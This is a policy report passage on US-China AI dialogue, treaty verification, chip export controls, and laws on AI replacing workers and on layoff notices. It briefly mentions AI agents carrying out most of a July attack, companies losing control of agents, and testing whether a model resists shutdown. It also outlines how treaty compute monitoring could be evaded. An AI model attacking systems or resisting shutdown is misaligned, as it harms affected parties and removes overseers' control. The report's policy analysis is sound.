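The two governments may also disagree about p. If American officials believe it is 1% and Chinese officials believe it is 3%, the United States will race, and China will race because it expects the United States to. Persuading only one government of the danger is therefore not enough.

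The game leaves out much, including other countries and the chance to respond over time. Countries can often sustain an agreement by threatening to resume racing if the other side cheats, but the threat is useless if the cheater has already won.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026, and both governments published lists of the results. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), announces a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (China Military, 2026) lists the same two items but uses the term "AI" instead.

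The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and he described this as one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

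| Subject | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments' written lists, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both written lists, with no definition of an incident |
| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Bessent's prepared speech of November 10, as something he expected |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's television interview of November 20 |
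| A limit on training, or a ban on superintelligence | Neither written list, nor Bessent's remarks |

Bessent's statements, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave the scope of the military agreement unclear. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone choosing one target would fall under the first phrase but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement also would not cover a civilian company that lost control of its AI agents.

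The incident channel could help in that case. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call from Washington might persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident rather than an attack. But American officials can pass on only what they know, and no federal AI law required OpenAI to tell them about the July attack. The 72-hour reports in the FRONTIER Act would make the channel more useful.

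The channel's scope is also unsettled. Stan reports that before the September summit the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that count as national-security threats. Under that test, perhaps neither government would have mentioned the early signs of trouble at OpenAI.

### China's rules on loss of control

Chinese law does less about loss of control than Xi's speeches might suggest. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The assessment largely concerns the chatbot's output, including any politically forbidden content. The rules exempt developers that do not offer their AI to the public in China, so they would not have covered an internal research model like the one behind most of the July attack.

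Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for better monitoring of AI risks but only in general terms. A safety framework that Chinese standards officials published in September 2025 discusses loss of control directly, but companies do not have to follow it. (Chinese law on dismissing workers replaced by AI appears in the next section.)

China regulates AI, but its existing rules are not evidence that it is holding back on development. Xi's calls for human control are also weak evidence of restraint, because a country that is behind benefits if the country ahead slows down. The United States could learn more by proposing a specific measure, such as letting experts from both countries watch a test of whether a model resists shutdown, and seeing whether China accepts.

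### The Manchester Compact and the United Nations

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

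None of these principles yet has a threshold, a deadline or a penalty. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and these could supply some of the detail. But according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute has also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. A government could therefore agree to the first principle without knowing how to meet it.

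*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) says the effort needs both the United States and China to take part. The G20 works by consensus, and the United States has already asked it not to govern AI. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, both countries signed a non-binding declaration on AI risk, but the summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*. The Manchester Compact could have similar practical results without being a treaty.

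Britain is also putting international agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). This order is questionable, because Parliament could require incident reports from Google DeepMind, a leading developer with headquarters in London, without waiting for other countries. British diplomats could then point to a working law.

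The UN has wider membership but little power over AI companies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel that later examined the July incident, along with an annual dialogue among governments. The panel can assess evidence but cannot make rules. The Security Council can bind countries, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in September technology executives urged the UN to act. For now, the panel may help most by providing a shared estimate of the danger, since the two-country game depends heavily on what each side believes.

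### What a binding treaty would need

Some American politicians want more than a dialogue. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", and the Sanders-Casar bill would instruct its new department to seek a global ban on superintelligence. An enforceable treaty would need a limit that both countries define the same way, a count of the chips and data centres that could be used to exceed it, inspectors with access to them, and an agreed response to violations.

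In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the common 10^26 threshold, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

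The figure of 16 chips is small because of the training limit of 10^24 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years at full speed to reach the limit. A cheater could do little with a single undeclared group that small, but someone who secretly connected 100 chips could reach the limit in under four months.

Inspectors would have trouble finding those 100 chips by looking for the building that houses them. With cooling, the chips might use 140 kilowatts, no more than many ordinary commercial buildings. Even a 10^26 run on ten thousand chips might need only 14 megawatts, an amount a factory could also use. The treaty would therefore have to require tracking chips from the plants that make them. That is feasible for new chips, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones, but inspectors would also have to find millions that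 companies have already bought, some of which have been smuggled.

Treaty members may find it hardest to agree on how to respond to violations. They could impose sanctions or stop supplying chips, but a country close to building superintelligence might think it was worth those penalties. Threatening force would be a stronger deterrent, but it could start the kind of war the treaty was partly meant to prevent.

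### Whether inspectors could verify it

In 2020, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered a general explanation of why arms control is so rare. Each country needs to see enough to know that the other is complying, but what it sees may help it win a war. Often, any inspection thorough enough to verify compliance would reveal too much for the inspected country to be safe.

This problem is especially serious for AI. A data centre used to train a banned model looks much the same from outside as one used to answer customers' questions. To tell them apart, an inspector needs information about what the chips are doing, and gathering it could expose any trade secrets or military plans on the same chips.

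Special equipment could ease the problem by reporting how much training a chip had done without revealing the data or the model. In a 2025 study of AI verification, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six partly independent methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They thought countries could eventually use these methods to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but much of the technology had yet to be built or tested against determined cheating. Governments could pay for that work now, before they agree on a limit.

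Better training methods weaken a treaty's compute limit just as they weaken a national threshold, and better hardware monitoring would not detect them. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. The ban covers work on more efficient training methods, but inspectors would struggle to detect that work because a small team can do it with few chips. Verification is much more believable for a pause of a few years on very large training runs than for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

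### What chip controls can and cannot do

Without a treaty, the United States has limited China's access to computing power since 2022 by restricting sales of advanced AI chips. The restrictions fall under the same body of export law that it probably used against Anthropic in June. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few as they tried to develop their own.

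For years, a Chinese company could avoid the restrictions by renting chips in another country, because the chips never entered China. A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits.

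A US interim final rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations. Enforcement will depend partly on data-centre owners knowing who their customers are, because a Chinese developer could rent through a local firm that it does not formally own.

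Controls like these can make frontier training slower and more expensive in China, which gives the United States more time. They cannot make either country's models safer, and American companies can waste the extra time racing each other. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind", but once it catches up, the United States will have much less control over the chip supply.

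Export controls and treaties can also work against each other. A company that smuggled its chips has a strong reason to hide them from inspectors, so a treaty might need an amnesty for chips that countries declare by a certain date. But controls could help secure a treaty, because access to better chips is one of the few things the United States could offer China for accepting inspections, and withdraw if China cheated.

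### Models that cross borders

An American company could not escape an American training limit by renting computing abroad, because Congress can apply a law to what American companies do overseas. A new company registered in another country might escape it, particularly if it bought chips from a country outside the export controls.

Open-weight models escape regulation more easily, because the developer only has to publish the weights once. Congress could ban American companies from releasing dangerous models this way, but it has little power over a Chinese developer that does so. A ban on downloads would be very hard to enforce against people using private connections.

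A treaty could stop developers from training and publishing new models, but it would do little about the ones already online. Some of the largest open models run on 8 or 16 chips, which is within MIRI's draft limit for undeclared chips. Countries would therefore have to agree on the treaty before someone published a model too dangerous to leave in private hands.

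## Limits on replacing workers with AI

In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss someone because software is cheaper. Many other countries require a valid reason, talks with staff or an attempt to find the worker another job. These rules make replacement slower and more expensive, but they protect people who already have jobs much more than people looking for one.

### Dismissal at will

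Under the American doctrine of employment at will, an employer can end most jobs at any time, without severance pay, for any reason the law does not forbid. The law forbids firing someone because of characteristics or conduct such as race, sex, age or union activity, but it does not forbid replacing them with a cheaper machine. If a layoff fell mostly on people over 40, they could bring an age-discrimination claim, but the employer could usually defeat it by showing that it chose which jobs to cut based on the tasks involved.

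State courts have added three exceptions to at-will employment since the 1970s. The public-policy exception protects people fired for reasons such as refusing to break the law. The implied-contract exception holds an employer to a promise of job security, such as one in a staff handbook. The good-faith exception, which few states accept, covers cases like firing a salesman to avoid paying his commission. Only the implied-contract exception is likely to help someone replaced by AI, and employers can avoid it by stating in the handbook that they don't promise job security.

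Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary period. But its statute counts a legitimate business reason as good cause, and saving money with software would probably qualify. California legislators considered going further in SB 951 but dropped its worker protections, leaving a bill about layoff notices (see the next section).

### Reasons and consultation in Germany

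Under German law, an employer needs a reason to dismiss most employees who have worked for more than six months at a workplace with more than ten staff. The reason must relate to the worker's conduct, the worker's ability to do the job, or urgent business needs. Replacement by AI falls under business needs.

Suppose an insurer in Cologne wants software to do the work of 50 of its 200 claims clerks, and the staff have elected a works council to represent them. The insurer must tell the council about its plans for AI, and the council can bring in an expert at the insurer's expense. The two sides then negotiate over whether and how to make the change. The council can't veto the job cuts, but if the two sides can't agree on compensation, a conciliation board can impose a "social plan" that usually includes severance pay.

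The insurer must then choose whom to dismiss by comparing clerks in similar jobs on age, length of service, family obligations and severe disability. This tends to protect older clerks at the expense of younger ones. The insurer must consult the council before each dismissal, or the dismissal is void. A clerk has three weeks to challenge the dismissal in court. The court will examine whether the work has really gone and whether the insurer had a vacancy that the clerk could fill after reasonable retraining, but it will not normally judge whether the insurer was right to buy the software.

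Works councils have more power over technology that can monitor staff, because the employer needs their agreement to introduce it. This power is meant to protect staff from surveillance, so it does not cover every use of AI. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer could not see what they did in those accounts.

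French law is even more explicit that technology can justify dismissal. It lists technological change among the grounds for economic dismissal, as Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal* points out. The employer must first try to retrain or redeploy the worker. Britain also accepts redundancy as a fair reason for dismissal if the employer consults staff and considers other work for them. In all three countries, a careful employer can replace people with AI, but it must spend time and money to do it.

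### The Chinese rulings

Chinese courts and arbitrators have been less willing to accept AI as a reason for dismissal. Between December 2025 and November 2026, local authorities published four cases in which an employer dismissed a worker after automating their work, and the worker won each time.

| Where and when published | Worker | Other work offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, December 2025 | Map-data collector, employed since 2009 | No proof of talks about a new role | Damages at twice the statutory severance |
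| Hangzhou, April 2026 | Supervisor who checked AI answers | A lower post at 40% less pay | More than 260,000 yuan |
| Guangzhou, June 2026 | Graphic designer | No proof that the firm offered its new design post | About 35,000 yuan on top of 41,000 already paid |
| Yantai, November 2026 | Cashier, employed since 2015 | The firm ruled out other posts before talks began | 78,000 yuan on top of the severance already paid |

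All four employers relied on Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law. The article allows dismissal when a "major change in objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides have failed to agree on a new one. The employer must pay severance and give either 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay. The dispute is about whether adopting AI counts as a "major change".

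The Beijing arbitrators held that replacing a job with AI was not a "major change in objective circumstances." According to 北京日报's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确:构成违法解除* (2025), they limited the phrase to events that a company can neither foresee nor resist, such as a natural disaster or a policy change that forces it to move. They reasoned that this company had chosen AI to stay competitive, so it could not pass the risk to its employee. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that two courts upheld the award.

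The Hangzhou worker, whom the court identified only as Zhou, earned 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640). The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that his employer offered him a post at 15,000 yuan and ended his contract when he refused. The court found that the pay cut made the offer unreasonable. It also noted that the company was not downsizing or in financial difficulty, according to Pak's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026).

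The Guangzhou court gave employers more leeway. Its judge, Chen Shiyuan, told 工人日报 in *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗？* (2026) that courts should decide case by case whether AI's takeover of a job had become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control. As AI spreads, an employer whose competitors have all automated can more easily argue that it had no choice, but it will find it much harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the change.

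In Yantai, the employer lost partly because it did not prove that new finance software had eliminated the cashier's job. According to 水母网's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工 法院：用人单位构成违法解除劳动合同* (2026), the company's documents showed only how it had decided to reorganise, and others in the finance department were still working as usual. The company's union had also objected to the dismissal in writing.

### What the rulings leave open

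These cases do not make it illegal to replace workers with AI in China. Article 41 of the same law allows mass redundancies because of "major technological innovation" if the employer consults staff and reports its plan to the labour authorities. Law professor Shen Jianfeng, quoted in *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？* (周, 2026), argues that AI does not belong under Article 40 because the legislature had already covered new technology in Article 41. A lawyer quoted in the same piece says employers rarely use Article 41 because its standards are unclear and its procedure is strict and expensive.

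Employers can also replace workers unlawfully if they are willing to pay, because the usual remedy is damages. Statutory severance is generally one month's pay for each year of service, and damages for unlawful dismissal are double that. For a worker with ten years of service who earns 10,000 yuan a month, a lawful dismissal costs the employer 100,000 yuan and an unlawful one costs 200,000. If software saves the worker's full wage, the employer recovers the extra 100,000 yuan in ten months. A worker can ask for the job back instead, which would cost the employer more, but few people want to return to a company that has just fought them in court.

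The rulings also do not bind other courts. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases* explains that only "guiding cases", which the Supreme People's Court itself approves, are binding in practice. "Typical cases" signal policy and influence judges. The four AI cases come from local bodies, so a court in another province could disagree with them, though similar reasoning in four cities makes this less likely.

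Employers may find it easier to give another reason for dismissing a worker than to keep the worker. In *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026), a 虎嗅网 commentary, Zhang Ying points out that courts examine the reason an employer gives, so a company can cite poor performance or a reorganisation instead of AI. It could also use AI to cut a team from ten people to three. The job would still exist, and each of the seven dismissals might look lawful on its own. Zhang worries that the rulings therefore punish companies that are honest about AI.

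Workers with a good legal case may still struggle to pursue it. In Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), Eli Friedman, a Cornell University professor who studies Chinese labour, said the Chinese state has neither the capacity nor much interest in rigorously enforcing its own labour laws.

In October 2026, China's State Council issued guidance meant to address job displacement before workers are dismissed. The text, printed in 凤凰网's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), encourages companies to warn affected workers early and help them move to other jobs. It directs officials to review employment risks when they assess certain AI projects, and to favour automation where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous. The guidance sets no penalties and does not define how large an effect on jobs would justify a review.

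Redeployment also depends on other jobs being available, however willing the company is. The retailer JD.com plans to train 700,000 delivery and warehouse workers to maintain robots, but Zhang reports that robot maintenance is expected to provide only about 10,000 jobs, enough for about one in seventy of those workers.

### Jobs that the law reserves for people

Some laws require employers to use a human worker even when they would rather automate the job. Legislators usually defend these laws as safety measures, while the unions that support them also want to keep the jobs. These aims can lead to different rules. If the aim is safety, one person supervising ten trucks from a control room may be enough, and the requirement should end once driverless trucks prove safer. A rule meant to protect employment would need a person in every cab, even if that person had nothing to do.

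California's AB 316 was meant to protect both safety and jobs. The 2023 bill, which the Teamsters union backed, would have required a trained human operator in heavy autonomous trucks, at least until the state had studied their safety. Governor Newsom vetoed it because regulators already had the power to set safety rules. He separately asked the state's labour agency to study how driverless trucks would affect employment. It was sensible to handle the two issues separately, but a study would not by itself protect drivers' jobs. Newsom vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

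Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Companies cannot offer chatbot therapy, and licensed therapists cannot let AI make treatment decisions, though they can use it for paperwork. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. State officials said the law would protect patients from unqualified products and protect therapists' jobs.

Patient safety is a much stronger reason to ban therapy chatbots than protecting jobs. A chatbot that mishandles a suicidal patient can do irreversible harm, and the patient may not be able to judge its advice. Therapists are scarce in much of the country, so many people who lose access to a chatbot won't get a therapist instead, and in those cases the ban protects no jobs. The ban would be easier to defend if the state reviewed it against evidence on patients' health and allowed products that passed clinical trials.

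### Limits in union contracts

Unions can negotiate limits on AI that legislators will not pass. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract that followed, studios could not treat AI as a writer or its output as source material, either of which might have reduced a human writer's credit and pay. Writers could use AI with the studio's consent, but studios could not require them to use it and had to disclose when they gave a writer AI-generated material.

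None of this stopped a studio from hiring fewer writers. A different clause did more to protect jobs, and it could be enforced without proving what AI had done. It set minimum staff sizes for many television shows, such as five writers for a season of 7 to 12 episodes.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won stronger limits on automation. After a three-day strike in October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association agreed to a six-year contract that keeps a ban on equipment that works without human involvement. Port operators can introduce partly automated machines, but they must agree on staffing with the union. The dockworkers had unusual bargaining power because they could close ports from Maine to Texas, and few office workers could cause similar disruption.

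The unions enforce these clauses themselves. A union that suspects a breach files a grievance, and if the two sides can't settle it, a private arbitrator decides. Union officials know the work better than a government inspector would. But the clauses protect only people the contract covers, and only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. The contracts also expire. The writers' 2023 contract ran until May 2026, and the dockworkers' runs until September 2030.

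A union can also agree to automation in exchange for payment. In 1960, West Coast dockworkers let employers bring in new machinery in return for a fund of about $5 million a year, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed the earnings of registered workers. The deal gave existing workers a share of the savings, but it did not preserve the same number of jobs for the next generation.

### Whether job protection saves jobs

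Protection against dismissal can help current staff and hurt applicants. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year, software that could do the job costs $40,000 a year, and a rule makes dismissing the worker cost $30,000. Replacing the worker takes three years to pay off, so an employer that expects better software soon may wait. If the job is already vacant, however, the employer saves $10,000 in the first year by buying the software instead of hiring. And if the employer sees a 50% chance of having to dismiss a new worker later, the rule adds $15,000 to the expected cost of hiring.

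American state courts adopted their exceptions to employment at will in different years, so economists could compare changes in employment and wages between states that had adopted an exception and states that had not. *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006) found that the implied-contract exception reduced state employment rates by 0.8% to 1.7%. In a state with 5 million workers, that is 40,000 to 85,000 fewer jobs. At first, employment fell most among women and less-educated workers, who change jobs more often. In the long run, it fell more among older and more-educated workers, perhaps because they were the most likely to sue. The other two exceptions had no robust effect on employment or wages.

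In a 2007 study, David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler used the same changes in state law to examine individual businesses, including manufacturing plants. After courts adopted the protections, employment changed less from year to year and fewer new firms opened. Plants also used more capital per worker and became less efficient overall. This is some evidence that job protection speeds up automation, since employers who find it risky to hire may buy machines instead. But the study also found strong employment growth after the protections were adopted, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. The economists called their findings tentative.

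Germany's experience with industrial robots fits the example more closely. In a 2021 study of German employment records, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced manufacturing employment, but that new service jobs made up for the loss. An early version of the estimates put the loss at about two manufacturing jobs per robot. People already working in the affected plants became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different role. The harm fell mainly on young people, because the plants created fewer openings for them. The study cannot show how much German dismissal law contributed to these results, since unions, works councils and apprenticeships may also have helped people change roles.

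Evidence from court rulings in the 1980s and from factory robots may not apply to AI, which can improve greatly within a single notice period. But American employers seem to be adjusting to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people, so stricter dismissal rules would not directly help those who aren't hired and could leave them worse off.

### The case for protection anyway

Losing a long-held job often costs a worker much more than a few months' pay. In a 1993 study of Pennsylvania workers, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that people who lost such jobs during the 1980s still earned about 25% less than expected some five years later. For the $50,000 worker in the example, that would be $12,500 a year, more than the $10,000 the employer saves. A severance requirement gives employers a financial reason to consider this loss, which they don't have when they can dismiss people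 without paying anything.

Job protection can also help an employer introduce AI more smoothly. Clerks who expect to lose their jobs to the software have good reason not to explain the unusual cases that only they know how to handle. They have more reason to help if the employer must look for another role for them before dismissing them. A works council may also know which tasks the software does badly, and can tell the employer before it dismisses the people who can do them.

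Fixed severance pay and a duty to offer suitable vacancies would provide many of these benefits with less risk to hiring than an open-ended right to sue, because an employer could estimate the cost in advance. Requiring the same severance whatever the cause of a redundancy would also remove the incentive to hide AI's role that Zhang describes. But severance can be too small for the people who most need it. Zhou's award in Hangzhou was about ten months of his old salary, and more than a year after losing his job he had not found a comparable one.

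## Layoff notices and reporting on AI's effect on jobs

WARN laws, named after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988, require employers to announce mass layoffs in advance but do not prevent them. New York, Connecticut and California have each added AI to what these notices cover, partly to help workers and partly to learn how many jobs AI is eliminating. The states may not learn much, because they rely on employers' own explanations for the layoffs.

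### How a WARN law works

California's version, Cal-WARN, covers smaller layoffs than the federal act. *SB 951* (2026), a staff analysis for state legislators by the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, describes both laws.

| | Federal act | Cal-WARN |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | 100 or more full-time employees | 75 or more employees, including part-time |
| Mass layoff within 30 days | 500 people, or 50 if they are at least 33% of a site's full-time staff | 50 people |
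| Notice period | 60 days | 60 days |
| Who gets the notice | Workers or their union, the state, the local elected leader | Workers, the state, the local workforce board, local elected leaders |
| Owed to each worker for missing notice | Up to 60 days' pay and benefits | Up to 60 days' pay and benefits |

Suppose a San Diego company with 300 full-time staff lays off 60 of them. Cal-WARN applies, but the federal act does not, because the layoff affects only 20% of the workforce. If the workers each earn $60,000 a year and the company gives no notice, it owes them about $10,000 each, or $600,000 in total. This back pay is the main deterrent, because the civil penalty California can add is at most $500 a day, or $30,000 over 60 days, and an employer avoids it by paying the workers within three weeks.

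The employer does not need permission for the layoff. The notice gives workers two months to look for another job while they are still being paid, and lets the local workforce board offer help with job searches and training.

### What an AI disclosure adds

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 951 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, according to KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026). The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), applies when AI or other automation that replaces jobs has caused a mass layoff, relocation or closure "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must then state at the top of its notice that the notice is for a technology displacement. It must also give the number, occupation and location of the layoffs substantially due to automation, the tasks the technology will take over, and the type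 of technology. The state's Employment Development Department will publish summaries of the notices and statewide figures every quarter.

This could help a laid-off clerk decide what to do next. If she knows software is taking over her tasks, she may train for different work instead of applying to a competitor that is about to buy the same software. A training office could use the same information to stop preparing people for that job.

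SB 951 is weak on enforcement, however, because it adds no penalty for leaving AI out of a notice. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, by the employment law firm Littler, notes that Cal-WARN's penalties, which are for failing to give notice, have not changed. A court might decide that a notice with a false or missing AI statement doesn't count as notice, but an employer could reasonably argue that it does.

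### How SB 951 became a disclosure law

The bill's author, Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, originally proposed a much stronger bill. The March 26, 2026 version would have required employers of any size to give 90 days' notice before automation eliminated the jobs of 25 workers or 25% of their workforce, whichever was less. Larger employers could not have discharged the affected workers during those 90 days and would have had to give them first claim on other jobs. Employers would also have had to report when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI.

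| Version | Notice | Layoffs covered | AI's role in the layoffs | Halted hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 90 days | 25 workers or 25% of staff | Whole or primary cause | Report to state and local officials |
| May | 60 days | 25 workers | Whole cause | Report to the state |
| July | 60 days | 50 workers | Whole or substantial cause | Report to the state |
| Signed in September | 60 days | 50 workers | Whole or substantial cause | A single state study |

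Employers' groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, asked for many of these changes. They wanted the notice period, size thresholds and definition of a worker to match Cal-WARN, which does not cover independent contractors. They also complained that the bill would have stopped employers from firing someone for misconduct during the 90 days. The Senate committee's staff raised the same issue, and Reyes soon allowed dismissal for "reasonable and substantiated cause". The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026) records that Reyes amended the bill again in May, changing the notice period to match Cal-WARN's and dropping the 25% test because it applied to small businesses.

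Employers also objected to naming the AI product and its supplier in a public notice, which they said could reveal trade secrets. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951* (2026) quotes their argument that an employer that blames a weak economy for layoffs does not have to publish its budgets. The final law requires employers to name only the type of technology. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a training office needs to know that a chatbot replaced the clerks but not which company supplied it.

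Local governments objected for a different reason to giving workers first claim on other jobs. This right could have overridden the competitive exams and seniority lists that many public employers use to fill posts. In July, Reyes agreed to move the layoff rules into Cal-WARN, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026). The change removed the right to other jobs, the limits on dismissal and the coverage of contractors.

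The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business group that opposed the bill, argued that nobody could show that AI was the whole cause of a layoff. The committee agreed and broadened the test to "in whole or in substantial part", so an employer could no longer avoid the law just by pointing to another cause.

In August the Assembly narrowed the duty to report halted hiring so that it covered only contractors and large employers, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, and then removed it. The department must instead send legislators a report on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028. The law lists four subjects for the report, including whether to require hiring notices, but the department has to cover only "one or more" of them. It could comply by summarising existing research.

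The final bill passed the Assembly 56 to 15 and the Senate 30 to 10 (LegiScan's *CA SB951*). The Chamber of Commerce still opposed it, citing compliance costs and possible penalties (Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)). That objection was fairly weak by then, since the law mostly adds a few lines to a notice employers already have to write.

### One company under the first and final versions

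Suppose an insurer in Fresno has 300 employees. It buys software and lays off 40 claims clerks. It also permanently stops hiring call-centre agents, so the jobs of 60 agents who left in the past three months will stay empty.

Under the March version, the insurer would have had to give the clerks 90 days' notice and first claim on its other vacancies. It would also have had to report the 60 empty posts and explain what technology was doing the work. Under the law Newsom signed, it does not have to report any of the cuts, because 40 layoffs are below Cal-WARN's threshold of 50 and the hiring notice was removed. The insurer has eliminated 100 jobs, equal to a third of its workforce, and none of them will appear in California's quarterly figures.

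A company that cut 50 clerks at once would have to file a notice describing AI's role. But Cal-WARN counts layoffs within a 30-day period, so the company could dismiss 40 clerks in March and another 40 in May without reaching the threshold.

### What New York's question produced

New York added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025. By mid-2026, employers had filed more than 160 mass layoff notices, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group told California legislators that none attributed the cuts solely to AI. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no notice cited AI at all.

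None of the 160 notices mentioned AI, which is suspicious. If AI had played a part in just one in 50 of those layoffs and every employer had answered honestly, there would be only about a 4% chance of that result. But some employers may have thought that AI counted only if it was the main cause. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, said that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". California's wording is clearer on both points.

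Connecticut became the second state with such a rule when its new AI law took effect in October 2026. Employers there must say in their WARN notices whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change. "Connected to" covers more layoffs than California's "substantial part" standard, so figures from the two states will not be comparable.

New York legislators have since tried a different approach. Their AI Labor Information Act would require annual reports from publicly traded corporations and from businesses with more than 50 employees in the state. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) lists what they would report:

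- employees displaced and hours cut because of AI
- jobs created and hours added because of AI
- posts left unfilled because of AI
- the business's reasons for using AI and how people oversee it

If the Fresno insurer were in New York, it would have to report all 100 jobs. The state would publish only totals by industry, region and size of business, whereas anyone can look up a WARN notice and see who filed it. Publishing only totals might lead companies to answer more honestly, but it would also make false answers harder for a union or journalist to spot.

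Both houses passed the act in June 2026 (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Governor Hochul had not signed it by early September, when lawmakers publicly urged her to act (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026).

### Federal reporting bills

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would collect similar information nationally. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in November 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026. Large companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. Under the Senate bill, they would report every quarter and also cover hiring, unfilled posts and retraining, so reporting would not depend on a layoff reaching a certain size.

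Hawley supports the bill by citing forecasts that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, makes a more careful case that doesn't depend on those forecasts being right. She says nobody yet knows "when, how or to what extent" AI will change the economy.

GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, assesses this bill and five others introduced in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026 in *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*. The six bills mainly aim to improve data or support training. GovAI doubts whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify which workers will lose their jobs next. It also questions whether training pilots and grants could grow quickly enough if AI affected jobs faster or more severely than earlier technologies did.

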